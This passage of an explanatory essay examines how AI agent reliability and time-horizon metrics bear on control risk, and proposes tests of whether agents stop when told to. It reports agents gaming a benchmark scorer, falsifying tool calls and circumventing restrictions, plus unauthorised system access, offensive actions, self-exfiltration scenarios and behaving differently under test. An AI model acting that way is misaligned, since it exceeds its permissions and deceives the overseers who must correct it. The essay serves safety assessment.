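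The causes are uncertain too. An impossible task gives an agent a strong reason to look for ways to cheat, so better tasks might have prevented much of the trouble at OpenAI. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because people also make impossible requests at work. If a user tells the billing agent to fix the bug by changing an unrelated file, the agent should report that it can't be done.

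In the four incidents that Anthropic studied, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, so it had some reason to believe that its targets weren't real. But a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic tested whether this belief explained Claude's actions by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This test is better evidence about the cause than the original incident because it changes one suspected factor and keeps the model the same.

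METR could not run a similar experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read the transcripts. It warns that its AI analysts often adopted the perspective of the agents under review, which may have made the agents' reasoning seem more acceptable than it was. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

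The agents in all these reports seem to have stayed close to their assigned work. In the incidents it studied, Anthropic found that the models never abandoned their exercises to pursue another project, and that they sometimes tried to stop the task. This is evidence against a hidden long-term plan, but an agent can do damage without one.

### Fewer broken rules

Newer models broke fewer rules in Rabanser and colleagues' airline customer-service tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar trend. On one test, Mythos Preview had a total failure rate of 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. When evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

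These improvements are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents become less obedient as they become more capable. But they are compatible with the incidents, because obeying had different consequences in the tests. In the airline tests, following the rules is usually part of the task, as when the correct result is to refuse an improper refund. An agent at OpenAI with an impossible task was certain to fail if it followed the rules. Newer agents may respect restrictions more often when they can still succeed, but work around some of them when they would otherwise fail.

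Some of the improvement in the airline tests may also reflect better arithmetic. Rabanser and colleagues count an incorrect charge or refund as a violation, and these errors remained the most common kind. An agent that learns to calculate refunds will therefore commit fewer violations, even if it is no more willing to accept a restriction.

Low rates per completion can also mislead, because the risk adds up when agents take many steps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). Suppose the true rate were 0.01% and an agent needed 500 completions to finish a long task. If each completion carried the same independent risk, about 5% of such tasks would include at least one circumvention. As time horizons lengthen, the rate per completion has to fall to keep the rate per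 task constant.

### The same number as a licence and a warning

People who deploy agents usually treat reliability as a reason to give an agent more autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a supervised pilot to live use, much as aircraft systems need certification. They also think the requirements should be stricter for agents with more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

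*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed version of this for banks and insurers. Each deployed agent would have a profile specifying what it may do, its setting, its safeguards and its level of autonomy. Autonomy levels run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within strict limits without anyone approving its actions at the time. The profile also sets "floors", pass-or-fail conditions such as never attempting a prohibited action. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however well the agent performs on average.

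This approach is safer than it might sound because Hsu and colleagues define a reliable agent as one that stays within its intended limits. An agent with a perfect pass^k would still be unreliable by this definition if it occasionally moved money without permission. Someone who justified more autonomy with pass^k alone would be using a different definition of reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. They therefore treat safety as a separate constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for any deterioration in it.

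People who worry about losing control of AI draw a more cautious conclusion from persistence. Soares, for example, argued that a capable agent might treat shutdown as one more obstacle. Both conclusions can be right, because a more reliable agent is more likely to reach its target, whether or not it is the right one.

Suppose an agent reaches whatever target it has with probability r, and its target is wrong in a share w of its tasks. The request might have been ambiguous, or the user might have changed her mind. Suppose also that failing to reach a right target costs $100, reaching a wrong one costs $10,000, and failing to reach a wrong one costs nothing. Then

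expected cost per task = $100(1 − w)(1 − r) + $10,000wr.

| Share of tasks with a wrong target | Cost at 90% reliability | Cost at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $19 | $11 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 5% | $460 | $496 |

With these figures, greater reliability helps if fewer than about one target in a hundred is wrong and does harm if more are. That threshold depends on the ratio between the two harms. A wrong target does little harm when an agent drafts emails for a person to check, so its developer can pursue reliability with little worry, but it could do enormous harm when an agent controls a power station.

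The result changes if people can stop the agent effectively. In the 5% row, greater reliability would reduce the expected cost if people halted at least 81% of the wrong-target runs before they did any damage. This requires someone to notice the problem in time and the agent to stop. A company that gets better at noticing problems and at making the agent stop has much less reason to fear a persistent agent.

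Reliability can weaken supervision. Hsu and colleagues point out that people who monitor a competent automated system tend to become slow and disengaged, and to readily approve whatever it proposes. Suppose an agent has a wrong target in five of every thousand tasks, and an attentive reviewer catches four of them. After months of good work, the reviewer pays less attention and catches only one or two. Three or four wrong actions now get through instead of one, although the agent's targets are no worse than before.

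To detect reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues would examine how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. Testers would also slip in wrong proposals, blocking them before they take effect, to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the agent is classified in the profile as more autonomous than its official settings suggest.

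### Counting one fact twice

An assessor who has already accounted for an agent's time horizon might add its goal-directedness as another risk factor. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the judgment about goal-directedness was based on.

Suppose the assessor starts with a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) that an agent would work around an instruction to stop. Suppose long time horizons are three times as common among agents that would do this as among agents that wouldn't. On learning that the agent has a long horizon, the assessor should raise the odds to 3 to 19, or 14%. If she then reasons that an agent with such a long horizon must be goal-directed, and triples the odds again, she gets 32%. The second increase is an error because she has learned nothing new.

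A separate test could justify changing the estimated probability that the agent would ignore a stop instruction. The assessor might move files and revoke permissions while the agent works. Suppose the agent works around both changes, and that among agents with similar horizons, those that would ignore a stop instruction are twice as likely as the others to do this. The probability then rises from 14% to 24%. If the agent instead reports the revoked permission and waits, and agents that would ignore a stop instruction are half as likely as the others to do that, the probability falls to about 7%.

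Double counting can also make a risk look too small. Some risk estimates multiply the probabilities of several conditions that must all hold for a disaster to happen. Suppose an assessor gives an 80% chance that future agents will manage month-long tasks and an 80% chance that they will be goal-directed. Multiplying these gives a 64% chance of both, which is correct if the two are independent. But if managing month-long tasks amounts to being goal-directed, the chance of both is 80%, and multiplying understates the risk.

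Existing measures probably overlap with capability to very different degrees. Scores on Brown and colleagues' adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, so the two share about 90% of their variance and an assessor who knows one score learns little from the other. The ability-adjusted measure from Everitt and colleagues should add more, since they found no strong relation between a model's capability and how fully it used its abilities. But that result rests on eight models from early 2025. The assessor also needs evidence that this extra information predicts something dangerous, and fuller use of ability when building block towers may not.

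### What power-seeking would require

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out conditions that an AI would probably have to meet before it sought power in worrying ways. It would have to make plans and carry them out coherently, and care about outcomes over a long enough period for power to be useful. Its circumstances would also have to make seeking power look better than its other options.

Reliability and time-horizon metrics mostly measure an agent's ability to carry out plans. An agent that finishes week-long projects can keep its actions organised for that long, at least on familiar kinds of work. The metrics are much weaker evidence of what the agent cares about. A billing agent that aims at correct invoices and one that aims at its user's approval might behave very differently if offered control of the accounting department.

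The length of a task also does not determine how far ahead an agent's goal lies. A programmer can spend a month on a project and stop thinking about it the day it ends, while an agent could spend ten minutes on something meant to have its effect next year. METR reports that some agents in the Hugging Face attack arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had ended. This is a small but notable sign of a longer view, but the wider effort concerned one benchmark over several days, which is far from a plan to gain lasting power.

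Reliability also affects an agent's incentives, because an agent has more reason to work around people if it usually succeeds. An assessor can therefore count an improvement in reliability under both execution and incentives without double counting, as long as she estimates the incentives for an agent with that level of skill. She also needs to know what the agent would lose by being caught and what it could achieve by asking permission. An agent that can get more computing time by filling in a request form has less reason to take it without permission.

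The metrics also leave out whether the agent accepts being stopped, since even an excellent planner may give up its target on request.

### How assessors use the metrics

METR uses time horizons to track how capable agents are, and investigates their conduct separately. It could not give a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol before the model was deployed in June 2026, and the following month Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. A more precise horizon would have helped an assessor judge how much Sol could accomplish, but not whether it would join an attack that its reasoning described as out of scope. The Decoder reports that after the attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and how training produced them. METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them.

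Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. SOFX, a security news site, summarises the company's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic considered eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, including the model inserting backdoors to help future misaligned models and copying itself to outside servers, and judged the overall probability "very low but not negligible". Much of Anthropic's confidence comes from the model's similarity to earlier ones, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour.

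An older model's clean record is reasonable evidence about its motives, but rising reliability weakens that evidence. The model might have had an undesirable target and rarely been able to reach it, so its record might partly reflect incompetence. A more reliable successor with the same target could behave much worse. Signs of misbehaviour can also go unnoticed for months. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test in January.

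Developers can also stop an agent without its cooperation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This reduces the danger from a persistent agent, but a successful block shows that the classifier worked. An assessor still doesn't know what the agent would have done if the classifier had missed the attempt.

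The proposal from Hsu and colleagues comes closer to measuring willingness to stop. Their tests put an agent in situations outside its authorised work and check whether it halts, refuses or asks for help. They also count attempted prohibited actions against the agent, even when safeguards block them. A payment agent would do well if it recognised that a transfer exceeded its limit and asked for approval. But an agent that is good at recognising written limits may still carry on when a person tells it to abandon a legitimate task halfway through.

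### Testing whether an agent stops

An evaluator could measure this with the billing bug. In some runs, the agent would lose access to a file because of a technical fault. In others, it would lose access to the same file at the same point, but with a message that the file's owner had withdrawn permission. In a third group, the user would tell the agent to stop work altogether. Every run would contain another route to the file, so the agent could always continue.

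| Agent | Finds another route after a fault | Finds another route after permission is withdrawn | Continues after being told to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up easily | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Persistent and deferential | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| Persistent whatever the obstacle | 90% | 85% | 60% |

In these invented results, the two persistent agents could have the same time horizon, pass^k and fault robustness. A company would need the other two columns to judge which agent it can safely give more autonomy. Comparing versions of one agent would also show whether training it to persist through faults makes it less willing to accept restrictions.

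Some evidence suggests that agents can tell the obstacles apart. In the fault-injection tests of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents honestly reported failure in most runs where they were denied permission. But those tests weren't designed to reward disobedience. A better test would vary how close the agent is to finishing, how easily it could get around the restriction, and whether obeying means failing the task, as it did for the OpenAI agents.

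Showing that failures are rare requires many trials. If an agent stops in all of 300 independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail to stop in no more than about 1% of similar cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Running that many tests may be affordable for a short task but very expensive for one that takes days. The result also applies only to situations like those in the tests. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass all 3,000 and still fail to stop in real use.

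The evaluator also needs records that the agent can't change. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all of them small experiments as far as it could tell. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not the people investigating them. But a test of whether an agent stops depends on the same kind of record, and an agent determined to pass the test has a reason to falsify the record to show that it stopped.
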